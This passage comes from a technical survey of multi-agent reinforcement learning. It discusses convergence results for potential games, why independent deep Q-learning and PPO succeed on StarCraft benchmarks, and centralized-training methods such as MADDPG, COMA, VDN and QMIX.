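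If training keeps visiting all the states, a point where every gradient is zero is a Nash equilibrium in these games, but it may be a bad one. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with $\Phi=0$ when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Increasing $\Phi$ leads to mutual defection and lowers the agents' total reward from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

Agents that share a reward can also get stuck at a suboptimal outcome. The climbing game has local peaks at (a, a), with a reward of 11, and at (b, b), with a reward of 7. If an agent's partner plays only a and b, the agent gains by switching from b to a only when the partner plays a at least 47% of the time. Near (b, b), gradient ascent therefore leads back to it.

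Few games have an exact potential. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, allows each agent's gain from changing its policy to differ from the change in the potential $\Phi$ by up to a fixed error. Agents that see only their own costs still keep the average gain from deviating small. Apart from logarithmic factors, the part of the bound that shrinks is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ if agents hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, and to $T^{-2/15}$ if they update at every step. Halving that part takes 16 times as long in the first case and 181 times as long in the second.

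The other parts of the bound don't shrink, and they depend on the error in the potential, biased estimates and how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. The bound also applies to the average over training, so the final policies could be worse. Etesami surveys earlier results, including a proof by Fox and colleagues that the current policies of independent natural policy gradient converge when the potential is exact.

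Under partial observation, an agent's best action may depend on everything it has seen. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study games with shared rewards or another potential structure, in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state. They assume that each new observation reduces the difference between any two beliefs about the state by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 20%, twenty steps reduce the effect of older information to about 1% of its original size, so agents can base their decisions on a short window of recent history.

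The resulting algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium without communication, and its complexity doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents. The complexity can still be large, because an agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has about 550 billion possible windows of length 20.

### From the theorems to neural networks

The table lists the main results for each device. "Own data" means the agent's own actions and rewards, plus the current state if the game has more than one.

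| Device | Game class | What converges | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Zero-sum and common-payoff matrix games | Average play | Own payoffs, others' actions |
| WoLF | A class of matrix games | Current policies | Own payoffs, whether the agent is winning |
| Two-speed policy gradient | Zero-sum Markov games | Slow player's policies, on average | Own data, agreed roles |
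| Slow value updates | Zero-sum Markov games | Values and average policies | Own data |
| Actor-dual-critic | Zero-sum and common-payoff Markov games | Current policies, up to exploration error | Own data |
| Fixed phases with inertia | Weakly acyclic Markov games | Current policies | Own data, shared timing |
| Shrinking log penalty | Zero-sum Markov games | Current policies | Own data |
| Optimistic gradient | Zero-sum matrix games | Current policies | Full gradients |
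| Independent natural policy gradient | Markov potential games | Current policies | Exact values of own actions |

Training with neural networks breaks several of the assumptions behind these results. Most of the proofs assume that each state has its own Q-values or action probabilities. In a network, an update for one state also changes the policy in others, so an agent can't hold one stage game fixed while it learns another. A policy at which the gradient is zero also may not be a best response, because the network may be unable to represent a better policy, or no small change to its weights may lead to one.

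The conditions on visiting states are just as hard to meet. A program learning Go never sees most positions, so bounds that depend on the time to reach every state don't apply. Engineers also tend to give all agents the same learning rate and choose one that makes training fast, but the proofs only hold for rates that shrink on a schedule or differ by large factors.

Averaging is also harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights generally doesn't average their policies. An engineer has to train another network to imitate the average policy or keep a population of past opponents. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy is easier to use, since it needs only the current and reference networks' action probabilities in the states visited during training. DeepNash uses the penalty this way, but without the convergence guarantee that the exact dynamics have.

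## Why independent deep Q-learning and PPO often work

Independent learners that use neural networks often score well, even though the networks break most of the assumptions behind the convergence theorems. Most of the evidence concerns two single-agent algorithms. Deep Q-learning reuses stored experience, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from fresh data and limits how far a policy moves in each round of updates.

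### Outdated experience in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning replaces the Q-table with a neural network. The agent saves each step of experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so the network doesn't overfit to the latest few steps. A target network, which is a delayed copy of the main one, keeps the training targets steady for a while but doesn't stop the agent's partners from changing their behavior.

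When several agents learn at once, the replay buffer contains experience with agents whose policies have since changed. Suppose the column player in matching pennies used to show heads 70% of the time and now shows it 40% of the time, and half of the row player's buffer predates the change. Across the whole buffer, the column player shows heads 55% of the time, so heads seems to earn the row player 0.1 and tails −0.1. The true values are now −0.2 and 0.2, so the row player picks heads when tails is better.

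Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tested two corrections in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The first, importance sampling, weights each record by the probability that the partners would take the recorded actions now, divided by the probability at the time. In the example, an old record in which the partner played heads gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and one in which the partner played tails gets 0.6/0.3 = 2. With these weights, the agent's old records of playing heads average −0.2, which is correct. But the agent needs its partners' action probabilities to compute the weights, so it is no longer fully independent.

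The second correction, called a fingerprint, extends each observation with the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time the agent recorded it. The network can then learn separate values for early and late partners instead of averaging over them.

Foerster and colleagues tried both corrections in small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one marine in a team of three or five, against an equal team run by the game's built-in AI. Plain replay beat no replay in every case, even though the stored records were outdated. Without replay, the agents overfitted to their own greedy policies once exploration became rare.

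Fingerprints greatly improved simple feed-forward networks. Importance sampling helped them only slightly, because late in training most of the importance weights were tiny, so few records had much influence. Recurrent networks, which remember earlier steps of an episode, gained less, and in the three-marine battle neither correction helped them. A recurrent network can infer from allies' random moves that a record comes from early in training.

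*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes simpler workarounds. Some researchers turned off experience replay or kept only recent experience. Others had all agents sample experience from the same time periods.

### How PPO limits each update

PPO avoids most of this problem by collecting new data with the current policies, training on it for a few passes, and then discarding it. For each recorded action, the agent estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average from that point. It also computes the ratio $\rho=\pi_{\text{new}}(a|o)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|o)$ between the action's new and old probabilities, given its observation $o$. It then maximizes the average of

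$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big),$$

where clipping replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearest end of that range.

With $c=0.2$, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.5 improves PPO's objective only until the probability reaches 0.6. If clipping enforced this limit perfectly, an action with probability 0.01 would need about 25 rounds of data to become nearly certain. A greedy Q-learner can make the same change in one small update.

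In independent PPO, each agent applies this objective to its own observations. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives every agent its own policy and value networks. In most of the StarCraft experiments below, all the agents in a team share one set of networks.

### Results on games

In an early demonstration, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent deep Q-networks to play the video game Pong against each other (*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agents learned to score efficiently when the rewards were competitive and to keep the ball in play as long as possible when they were cooperative.

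Much of the evidence between 2020 and 2022 came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and the enemy follows a fixed program. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared independent PPO with QMIX, a leading method that trains the agents' Q-values together. Independent PPO outperformed QMIX on three difficult maps. It also beat published results for MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value network receives the whole state during training.

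*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison on 23 maps, with six runs per map and up to 10 million steps. Independent PPO's median win rate matched or exceeded QMIX's on 21 of the maps. The table gives win rates in percent on the three difficult maps.

| Map | Independent PPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, as they cite it | Independent PPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
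|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |

Both studies found that independent PPO can do well on these maps, but their results for MAPPO differ. The same method's win rate can go from 0 to 100% between implementations, so much depends on details such as what the value network receives as input. Training can also be unreliable in ways the medians don't show. On 6h vs 8z, independent PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across the six runs.

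Yu and colleagues found a clearer limit to independent PPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25, about the same as MAPPO. With five players, it averaged 20.8, while MAPPO averaged 23.0.

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran a broader test of nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including independent versions of Q-learning and PPO. They gave methods that need fresh data ten times as many steps as methods with a replay buffer, reasoning that simulated steps are easy to generate. A robot team that learns from real experience couldn't collect the extra steps so easily. They also listed the main difficulty of each of their five groups of tasks, and named nonstationarity for only one, a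 set of navigation tasks. Success in the other groups may therefore be weak evidence that an algorithm copes well with changing partners.

Newer comparisons also favour simple methods. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (2025) reports that many algorithms with top results on StarCraft and simulated football may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks.

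*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared generic PPO-like methods with algorithms designed for competitive games with hidden information. The study computed exact exploitability for more than 7,000 training runs in five large games. The specialized algorithms, some of them based on fictitious play, failed to outperform the generic ones. Exploitability is a stricter test than win rate, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the generic methods came close to equilibrium.

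### How hard the StarCraft battles were

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) questioned whether the original StarCraft battles tested what researchers thought they did. Each battle started with the same units in the same places, and little that happened afterwards was random. The researchers trained teams whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity. These teams did as well as teams that could observe the battle on several maps, and had high win rates on others.

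Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX team's Q-values from the time step alone. For most of an episode, the error was only 5–10% of the average value. If agents can win by repeating a memorized sequence of moves, they don't need to respond to each other during a battle. But they still have to find sequences that work together while their partners are learning.

This criticism doesn't invalidate the best results for independent PPO, because the teams that couldn't see failed to learn on all three maps in the table above. They failed on only one other map.

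Ellis and colleagues then built a new version with random teams and starting positions, where policies that ignored the battlefield failed on every map. Even though agents now had to react to what they saw, independent PPO performed almost identically to MAPPO, its centrally trained counterpart, over three runs of 10 million steps. Neither was close to mastering the task, as the methods tested won roughly half of the battles between equal teams but very few when 20 units faced 23.

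### Which parts of PPO matter

Agents with a shared reward can't cycle if they take small enough exact gradient steps, but this alone can't explain the StarCraft results. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from both the policy and the value updates, the agents performed poorly on all six maps tested, even though they still had a shared reward, fresh data and shared network weights.

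The same experiment is the best evidence that clipping helps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that clipping the policy updates was essential, while clipping the value updates helped only on some maps. Without clipping, lowering the learning rate didn't produce the same gains. A lower learning rate shrinks every step, including useful ones, whereas clipping mainly stops further updates once the policy has moved a long way.

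Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in MAPPO. Setting $c$ to 0.2 or higher often led to worse policies, while 0.05 was slower on some maps but more stable. Training for 15 passes over each batch was worse than 5 or 10, especially on hard maps. They suggest that fewer passes and tighter clipping help because each agent's partners change less between batches.

That explanation is plausible, but these experiments can't confirm it because every agent in the team was learning. Clipping may also help an agent's own learning, since it was already popular in single-agent training, where there are no partners to stabilize. To separate the two effects, one could train a single agent with frozen partners and check whether clipping matters less.

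Fresh data can't be the whole explanation either. The unclipped agents trained on fresh data and did badly, and Foerster and colleagues' Q-learners did worse without a replay buffer than with one. Fresh data is less useful if there is too little of it or if it covers too few situations.

Sharing network weights had a large effect. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO teams with shared and separate networks on ten maps:

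| Map | Win rate with shared networks | Win rate with separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100% | 99% |
| corridor | 100% | 82% |
| 5m vs 6m | 89% | 44% |
| MMM2 | 91% | 13% |
| 6h vs 8z | 88% | 11% |

Shared networks did better on all ten. One reason may be that a shared network learns from every agent's experience, so in a team of ten it gets ten times as much data. Another may be that all the agents change in similar ways at the same time. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison only on MAPPO, and it can't separate these two explanations. But it suggests that many successes of "independent" PPO depend on sharing weights, a form of central training that agents run by different companies couldn't use.

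PPO's objective usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Pulling policies towards randomness can stop them cycling in zero-sum games. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) studied one policy gradient method with this kind of regularization in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. They proved that the best policies found during self-play approach an equilibrium of the regularized game. The final policies may be worse. The StarCraft experiments don't show whether the bonus matters there, because neither Schroeder de Witt and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues varied it separately in their ablations.

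Finally, agents can score well without reaching an equilibrium, so a high win rate isn't evidence of convergence. A StarCraft team only has to beat a fixed program, and a clumsy win counts as much as an efficient one. A team that wins 98% of its battles may contain agents that could still improve by changing their policies, or agents whose policies keep changing in ways that don't affect the result.

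### What the trust-region bound guarantees

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, tried to turn the argument about clipping into a theorem. A trust region is a limit on how far policies may move in one update. They consider $N$ agents with a shared reward, and assume that the agents' local states together make up the full state. If all the agents update at once, the expected return $J$ of agent $k$'s policy changes by

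$$J(\tilde\pi_k)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}U_j-\frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update, using how often states occurred before the update. $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute advantage. $\alpha$ is the total change in behaviour, which is the sum over all agents of the average total variation shift in their action probabilities. The last term is a penalty for how much the agents change each other's environment.

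If clipping lets each of the $N$ agents shift by up to $c$, then $\alpha$ can be as large as $Nc$, and the penalty grows with $N^2$. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest dividing a fixed budget $\delta$ equally among the agents, so that each may shift by at most $\delta/N$. This keeps $\alpha$ at or below $\delta$, but the penalty still grows in proportion to $N$.

For typical discount factors, the theorem doesn't guarantee steady improvement, although Sun and colleagues describe it that way. An agent that shifts by $d$ can at best move that much probability from actions with advantage $-\xi$ to actions with advantage $\xi$, which gains $2\xi d$. The agents' estimated gains therefore total at most $2\xi\alpha$. The penalty is $N\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this maximum, which is 495 times for five agents and $\gamma=0.99$. The right-hand side is therefore negative for any update that changes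 the policies, however small, so the theorem only limits the damage that a small joint update can do.

The single-agent bound behind PPO doesn't have this problem, because its penalty is proportional to $\alpha^2$. When the step is small enough, a positive estimated gain outweighs the penalty. A team with a shared reward can use that bound by treating its agents as a single agent, but it then has to estimate advantages for joint actions and limit the product of the agents' probability ratios. If ten agents each raise the probability of their action by 20%, the probability of their joint action rises about sixfold.

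Sun and colleagues' measurements are more useful than the bound. With the clipping range $c$ held fixed, the total shift in behaviour grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Across four StarCraft maps, $c=0.1$ gave the best returns, while learning with 0.5 and 1.0 soon stalled, especially in large teams. Sun and colleagues recommend values between 0.03 and 0.08 for teams of 10 or 27 agents, but warn that 0.01 can make learning too slow even in small teams.

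They also found that clipping doesn't strictly enforce its limit. With $c=0.1$, some ratios exceeded 1.2, and with $c=0.3$ some reached 1.6. Clipping only removes the incentive to move an action's probability further, so updates based on other data can still push it past the limit.

### Where independent PPO still fails

Small coordination games show that none of these features solves the problem in general. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested a version of the stag hunt that penalizes agents for failing to coordinate. Like Q-learners in the climbing game, independent PPO agents were prone to avoiding the best joint action because they are penalized for attempting it unless everyone else does too. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the agents can still reach a worse joint action through a series of small updates.

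Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that independent learners avoid this trap in StarCraft because a battle lasts many steps, which may break one difficult act of coordination into a series of easier ones. They didn't test this explanation.

Competitive games still produce cycles. In experiments by Rudd-Jones and colleagues, independent deep Q-networks cycled in matching pennies, even though similar networks learned to play Pong well.

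The explanations have very different levels of support:

| Explanation | Proved | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rewards | Small exact gradient steps raise the shared return | Not sufficient without clipping in StarCraft | Long tasks make coordination easier |
| Clipping | Small joint updates do limited damage | Essential to independent PPO on the StarCraft maps tested | It works by keeping partners steady |
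| Fresh data | Nothing specific to PPO | Not sufficient without clipping | Fewer passes help because partners change less |
| Shared weights | Nothing specific to PPO | Large gains for MAPPO in StarCraft | Agents benefit from changing together |
| Entropy bonus | Related methods approach a regularized equilibrium in zero-sum games | Not isolated in the StarCraft ablations | It stabilizes PPO in cooperative games |
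| Equilibrium isn't needed | A high score doesn't imply equilibrium | Teams win most battles against a fixed enemy | Successful teams are often far from equilibrium |

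## Centralized training with decentralized execution

Independent PPO often works even when an agent's partners are changing, but it gives the agent no information about what those partners are doing. Engineers who train all the agents in one simulator can use information that no agent will have after deployment. In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), the training algorithm uses every agent's observations and actions, and often the full state, while each deployed policy uses only its own agent's observations.

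### What stays fixed and what still moves

If the full state and all the agents' actions are known, the next state doesn't depend on how the agents chose those actions. For any two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi)=P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi').$$

Given the state and every agent's action, the mean rewards also stay the same when the agents' policies change. In matching pennies, for example, the row player receives 1 when both players show heads, however often the column player shows heads. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives this stationarity as a main motivation for its method.

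The equation covers only one step, but the Q-value of a joint action also includes the discounted value of the next state, which depends on what everyone does from then on. In the earlier crate example, the robot's value falls from 10 to 9.08 when its partner begins letting go with probability 0.01 per step. If both robots hold on now, the value of that joint action is 1 + 0.9 × 9.08 = 9.17, down from 10. Conditioning on the partner's action has reduced the shift from 0.92 to 0.83, a factor of $\gamma$. The worst-case bound on the shift shrinks by the same factor, so with $\gamma=0.9$ most of the nonstationarity remains.

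The policies also still update simultaneously. In the $xy$ game, a critic that has learned $xy$ perfectly gives the two agents the slopes $y$ and $x$, and the agents still spiral outward when they follow these exact gradients.

When agents share a reward, an algorithm can avoid the first problem by learning the optimal value of each joint action, which doesn't depend on any agent's current policy. The game is then an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the game this way is correct for a central planner but not for independent learners, because it doesn't determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will aim for.

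### MADDPG: a critic for each agent

Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG, is an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value estimate used only to train the actor. Agent $i$'s actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ maps the agent's own observation to a continuous action, such as a steering angle. The agent's critic $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ takes all the agents' actions and some state information $x$, such as all their observations.

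Training repeats two steps on records from a replay buffer. The critic first moves towards the target

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'\big(x',\mu_1'(o_1'),\dots,\mu_N'(o_N')\big),$$

where $Q_i'$ and the $\mu_j'$ are delayed copies of the networks, and $x'$ and $o_j'$ come from the next time step. The actor then follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

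The critic can still use old records, because it takes only the one-step outcome from them and gets the next actions from recent policies. But the actor's gradient uses the other agents' actions from the buffer, so the actor still improves partly against their past behaviour.

In MADDPG, each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have conflicting rewards. Computing a critic's target requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues suggest that an agent can instead learn models of those policies from the other agents' observations and actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods adopted its centralized critic.

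### COMA: one agent's contribution to a shared reward

When a team shares one reward, an agent may get credit for a teammate's good move. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this with a method called COMA. Its critic estimates $Q(s,\mathbf u)$ for the joint action $\mathbf u$, and agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf u)=Q(s,\mathbf u)-\sum_{u_i'}\pi_i(u_i'|h_i)\,Q\big(s,(u_i',\mathbf u_{-i})\big),$$

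where $h_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. The sum is a counterfactual baseline. It is the average value the team would have had if agent $i$ had drawn its action again while the others kept theirs.

In the climbing game, suppose the agent chooses uniformly at random and both agents play a. The reward is 11 and the baseline is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, so the agent's advantage is 17.33. If the partner plays b, the advantage of a is −22.33, and if the partner plays c, it is −3.67. Against a partner that also plays at random, the average advantage is −2.89 for a and 5.11 for c, so the agent still learns to prefer c.

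The baseline can't change this preference because it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Its contribution to the expected gradient is the baseline times $\sum_u\nabla\pi_i(u|h_i)$, which is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate.

Foerster and colleagues ran 35 trials of each method in four StarCraft battles. Average win rates ranged from 47% to 87% with COMA, from 39% to 83% with an ordinary state-value baseline, and from 18% to 63% with independent critics. The comparison between COMA and the state-value baseline isolates the effect of the baseline, but the comparison with independent critics mixes two differences. The centralized critics saw the whole map and had their own network, while the independent ones saw only local observations and shared most of their layers with the policy.

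### Centralized and decentralized critics compared

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this difference by giving both kinds of critic histories rather than the state. They proved that once the critics have converged, the decentralized one is an average of the centralized one:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\,\big|\,h_i,a_i\big].$$

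The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$, which doesn't involve the other agents' histories or actions, so the expected gradient is the same whether the averaging over them happens inside the critic or during the policy updates. The theorem assumes that the critics have converged for the current policies, that histories have a fixed length and a stationary distribution, and that the policies have the same parameterization in both cases.

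A centralized critic therefore can't lead agents to the best joint action in the climbing game, (a, a). It learns that (a, a) is worth 11, but the average value it assigns to a during training with a random partner is −6.33. The agents converged to (c, c) in 50 runs with each type of critic, while a single controller choosing both actions always found (a, a).

Lyu and colleagues also proved that the centralized critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the decentralized critic's. Their example is a breakfast game in which cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka give 1, and other combinations give 0. If the partner picks milk half the time, a decentralized critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5. A centralized critic assigns it 3 or 0 depending on the partner's choice, so its values have the same mean but a variance of 2.25. COMA's baseline would reduce this variance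 to 1.

In practice, neither type of critic fully keeps up with the agents' changing policies, but a decentralized critic is more biased towards old behaviour because it has to relearn its averages whenever a partner's policy changes. However, Lyu and colleagues found that the two types performed similarly on most tasks, which is consistent with the near-equal scores of independent and centralized PPO in many StarCraft battles.

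Where the results differed, the decentralized critics often did better. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can listen for it before opening the other door together. With a centralized critic, the agents gave up listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy policy updates, which make it hard for the agents to time their actions together.

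A longer analysis, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), examines critics that see the state but not the agents' histories. These critics are common, but under partial observability they can bias the gradient by an unbounded amount. In the tiger task, for example, listening doesn't move the tiger, so a state-only critic assigns the same future value before and after listening, and its values don't reflect the benefit of having listened. The bias also undermines COMA's proof of convergence to a local optimum, which Lyu and colleagues say is valid only with full observability. They recommend giving the critic both histories and state. The bias had little effect on many popular benchmarks, because those benchmarks hide little important information from the agents.

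### VDN and QMIX: splitting a joint value

Learning the optimal joint values gives a fixed target, but finding the best joint action takes a lot of computation. Value factorization builds the joint value from one utility per agent, so that each agent can find its own part of the best joint action independently. Seven agents with six actions each then compare 42 utilities in total instead of 279,936 joint values.

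*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest version, VDN, which uses a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf u)=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,u_i).$$

The agents' networks train together to bring $Q_{\text{tot}}$ close to $r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf u'}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h',\mathbf u')$, where a target network computes the maximum. Training requires only the team's reward, which the sum divides among the agents.

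Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a more flexible function:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge0\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's utility never lowers the total, so the total is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest utility. The function $f_s$ is a network with non-negative weights, and other networks compute those weights from the state.

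Rashid and colleagues showed the benefit of a monotonic mixture over a sum in a two-step game. The first agent chooses between a branch where the reward is always 7 and one where it is 8 if both agents then choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A monotonic mixture can represent the second branch exactly by counting the agents that choose B and mapping counts of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8. VDN can't, because it adds the agents' values. It learned a value of 6.51 for the best outcome in that branch and therefore chose the branch with the reward of 7.

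### A payoff matrix that QMIX gets wrong

A monotonic mixture has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever its partner does. The game below breaks this rule, because a is the best response to a and the worst response to b or c:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 2 | 2 |

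QMIX fits the monotonic table with the smallest squared error. If the table ranks a first for both agents, the lowest possible error is 8, with 3 for (a, a) and 1 in every other cell. If it ranks a last, the error can be as low as 2.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 7.2, with 0.6 throughout the first row and column and 2 in the other four cells. No monotonic table has a smaller error. The agents therefore choose b or c and earn 2 instead of 3, even though every joint action appears equally often in the data and the rewards have no noise.

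Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, make the same point with payoffs of 8 for (a, a), −12 in the rest of the first row and column, and 0 elsewhere. The example doesn't quite work, because the printed table has an error of 400, while one that ranks action a first has an error of 288.

To fix this, they give less weight to errors on joint actions other than the best one. In the game above, with a weight of 0.5 on those errors, the error is 4 if the table ranks a first and 6 if it ranks a last, so the agents choose correctly. They prove that a small enough weight always gives the right choice. Finding the best joint action takes a lot of computation, so the practical versions use approximations.

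*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that agents need to choose the right actions but don't need accurate values for every joint action. It therefore requires only that the best joint action consist of each agent's individually best action, a condition it calls Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Sums and monotonic mixtures satisfy IGM, but so do other joint value functions. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a sum of individual values, which must equal the joint value at the best joint action and be at least as high elsewhere. In the game above, each agent can assign 1.5 to a and 1 to each of b and c. The sum is then 3 for (a, a), 2.5 when only one agent plays a, and 2 otherwise.

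*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) compared learned values with true payoffs in two matrix games. QTRAN and the paper's own unconstrained method recovered the payoffs, but QMIX and the later factorization QPLEX did not. Recovering every payoff is a stricter requirement than IGM, because agents can choose the best joint action even when the learned values are inaccurate.

### When factorized Q-learning diverges

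Factorization can also make the values grow without limit. Suppose two robots earn 1 for every step on which at least one of them holds a crate. If both let go, the task ends with no reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal value is 10.

Let VDN train on data in which all four joint actions are equally common, and let $M$ be its current estimate of the best value. The target is $t=1+0.9M$ for the three joint actions that continue the task and 0 for the fourth. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the best-fitting sum in closed form. With two agents and data like these, it is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. For both robots holding on, this gives $t+t-0.75t=1.25t$, so each update changes the estimate to

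$$M\leftarrow1.25\,(1+0.9M)=1.25+1.125M.$$

The estimate starts at zero, passes the correct value of 10 on the sixth update, and reaches about 3,600 by the fiftieth. The sum can't represent the target, which was supposed to be fixed, and the fitting error feeds into the next target.

Training on data from the agents' current policies helps. If each robot lets go only 10% of the time, the factor 1.25 becomes 1.01, and the estimate settles at 11.1. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that such data give factorized Q-learning a fixed point and make it converge if it starts near the optimal values. They also prove that it converges from any starting point if the factorization can represent every function that satisfies IGM. QTRAN only approximates this condition, through penalties, while QPLEX builds it into the network, which may make QPLEX harder to scale.

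QMIX can represent the crate game exactly, but it has its own convergence problem. If two agents earn 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, two different monotonic tables fit the payoffs equally well. A contraction would have a unique fixed point, so Rashid and colleagues conclude that QMIX's update is not a contraction.

### Updating agents one after another

None of these methods stops agents from updating simultaneously. In the coordination game, two mismatched agents stay mismatched if both switch at once, but if they take turns, the first switch makes them match.

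*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turned this idea into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. They rely on a decomposition of the team's advantage. Let $Q(s,a_{1:m})$ be the value when the first $m$ agents' actions are known and the rest follow their policies. Then

$$A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[Q(s,a_{1:m})-Q(s,a_{1:m-1})\big],$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. In the climbing game with random play, the average reward is −3.44. If the first agent plays a, the expected reward falls by 2.89 to −6.33, and if the second also plays a, it rises by 17.33 to 11.

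In each round of training, the agents update in a random order. Each agent's update assumes that the agents before it follow their new policies and those after it follow their old ones. The agent can do this without new data by reweighting the recorded advantages by the ratios of the earlier agents' new to old action probabilities.

While one agent updates, the others' policies stay fixed, so the single-agent trust-region bound applies, and a small enough step in a good direction is guaranteed to raise the team's expected return. An agent that finds no such step can keep its policy, so the return never falls during a round.

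The guarantee requires a shared reward, exact advantages, policies that depend on the full state, and a limit on each policy update that holds in every state. In practice, the agents estimate advantages from samples, and neither algorithm enforces the limit in every state, because HATRPO limits only the average change in the policy and HAPPO uses clipping. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later gave the practical objectives more theoretical support by showing that both algorithms are instances of a general scheme with its own guarantees.

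Unlike many successful PPO teams, the agents don't need to share network weights. But their updates must run in sequence, and the products of probability ratios become noisier in large teams. The agents can also improve steadily and still end at a poor equilibrium, such as (b, b) in the climbing game.

### Where central training is unavailable

Each method requires some cooperation during training:

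| Method | Rewards | What the trainer needs from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Any | All observations and actions, and everyone's policies or models of them |
| COMA | Shared | All actions, and the state or all histories |
| VDN | Shared | All observations and actions |
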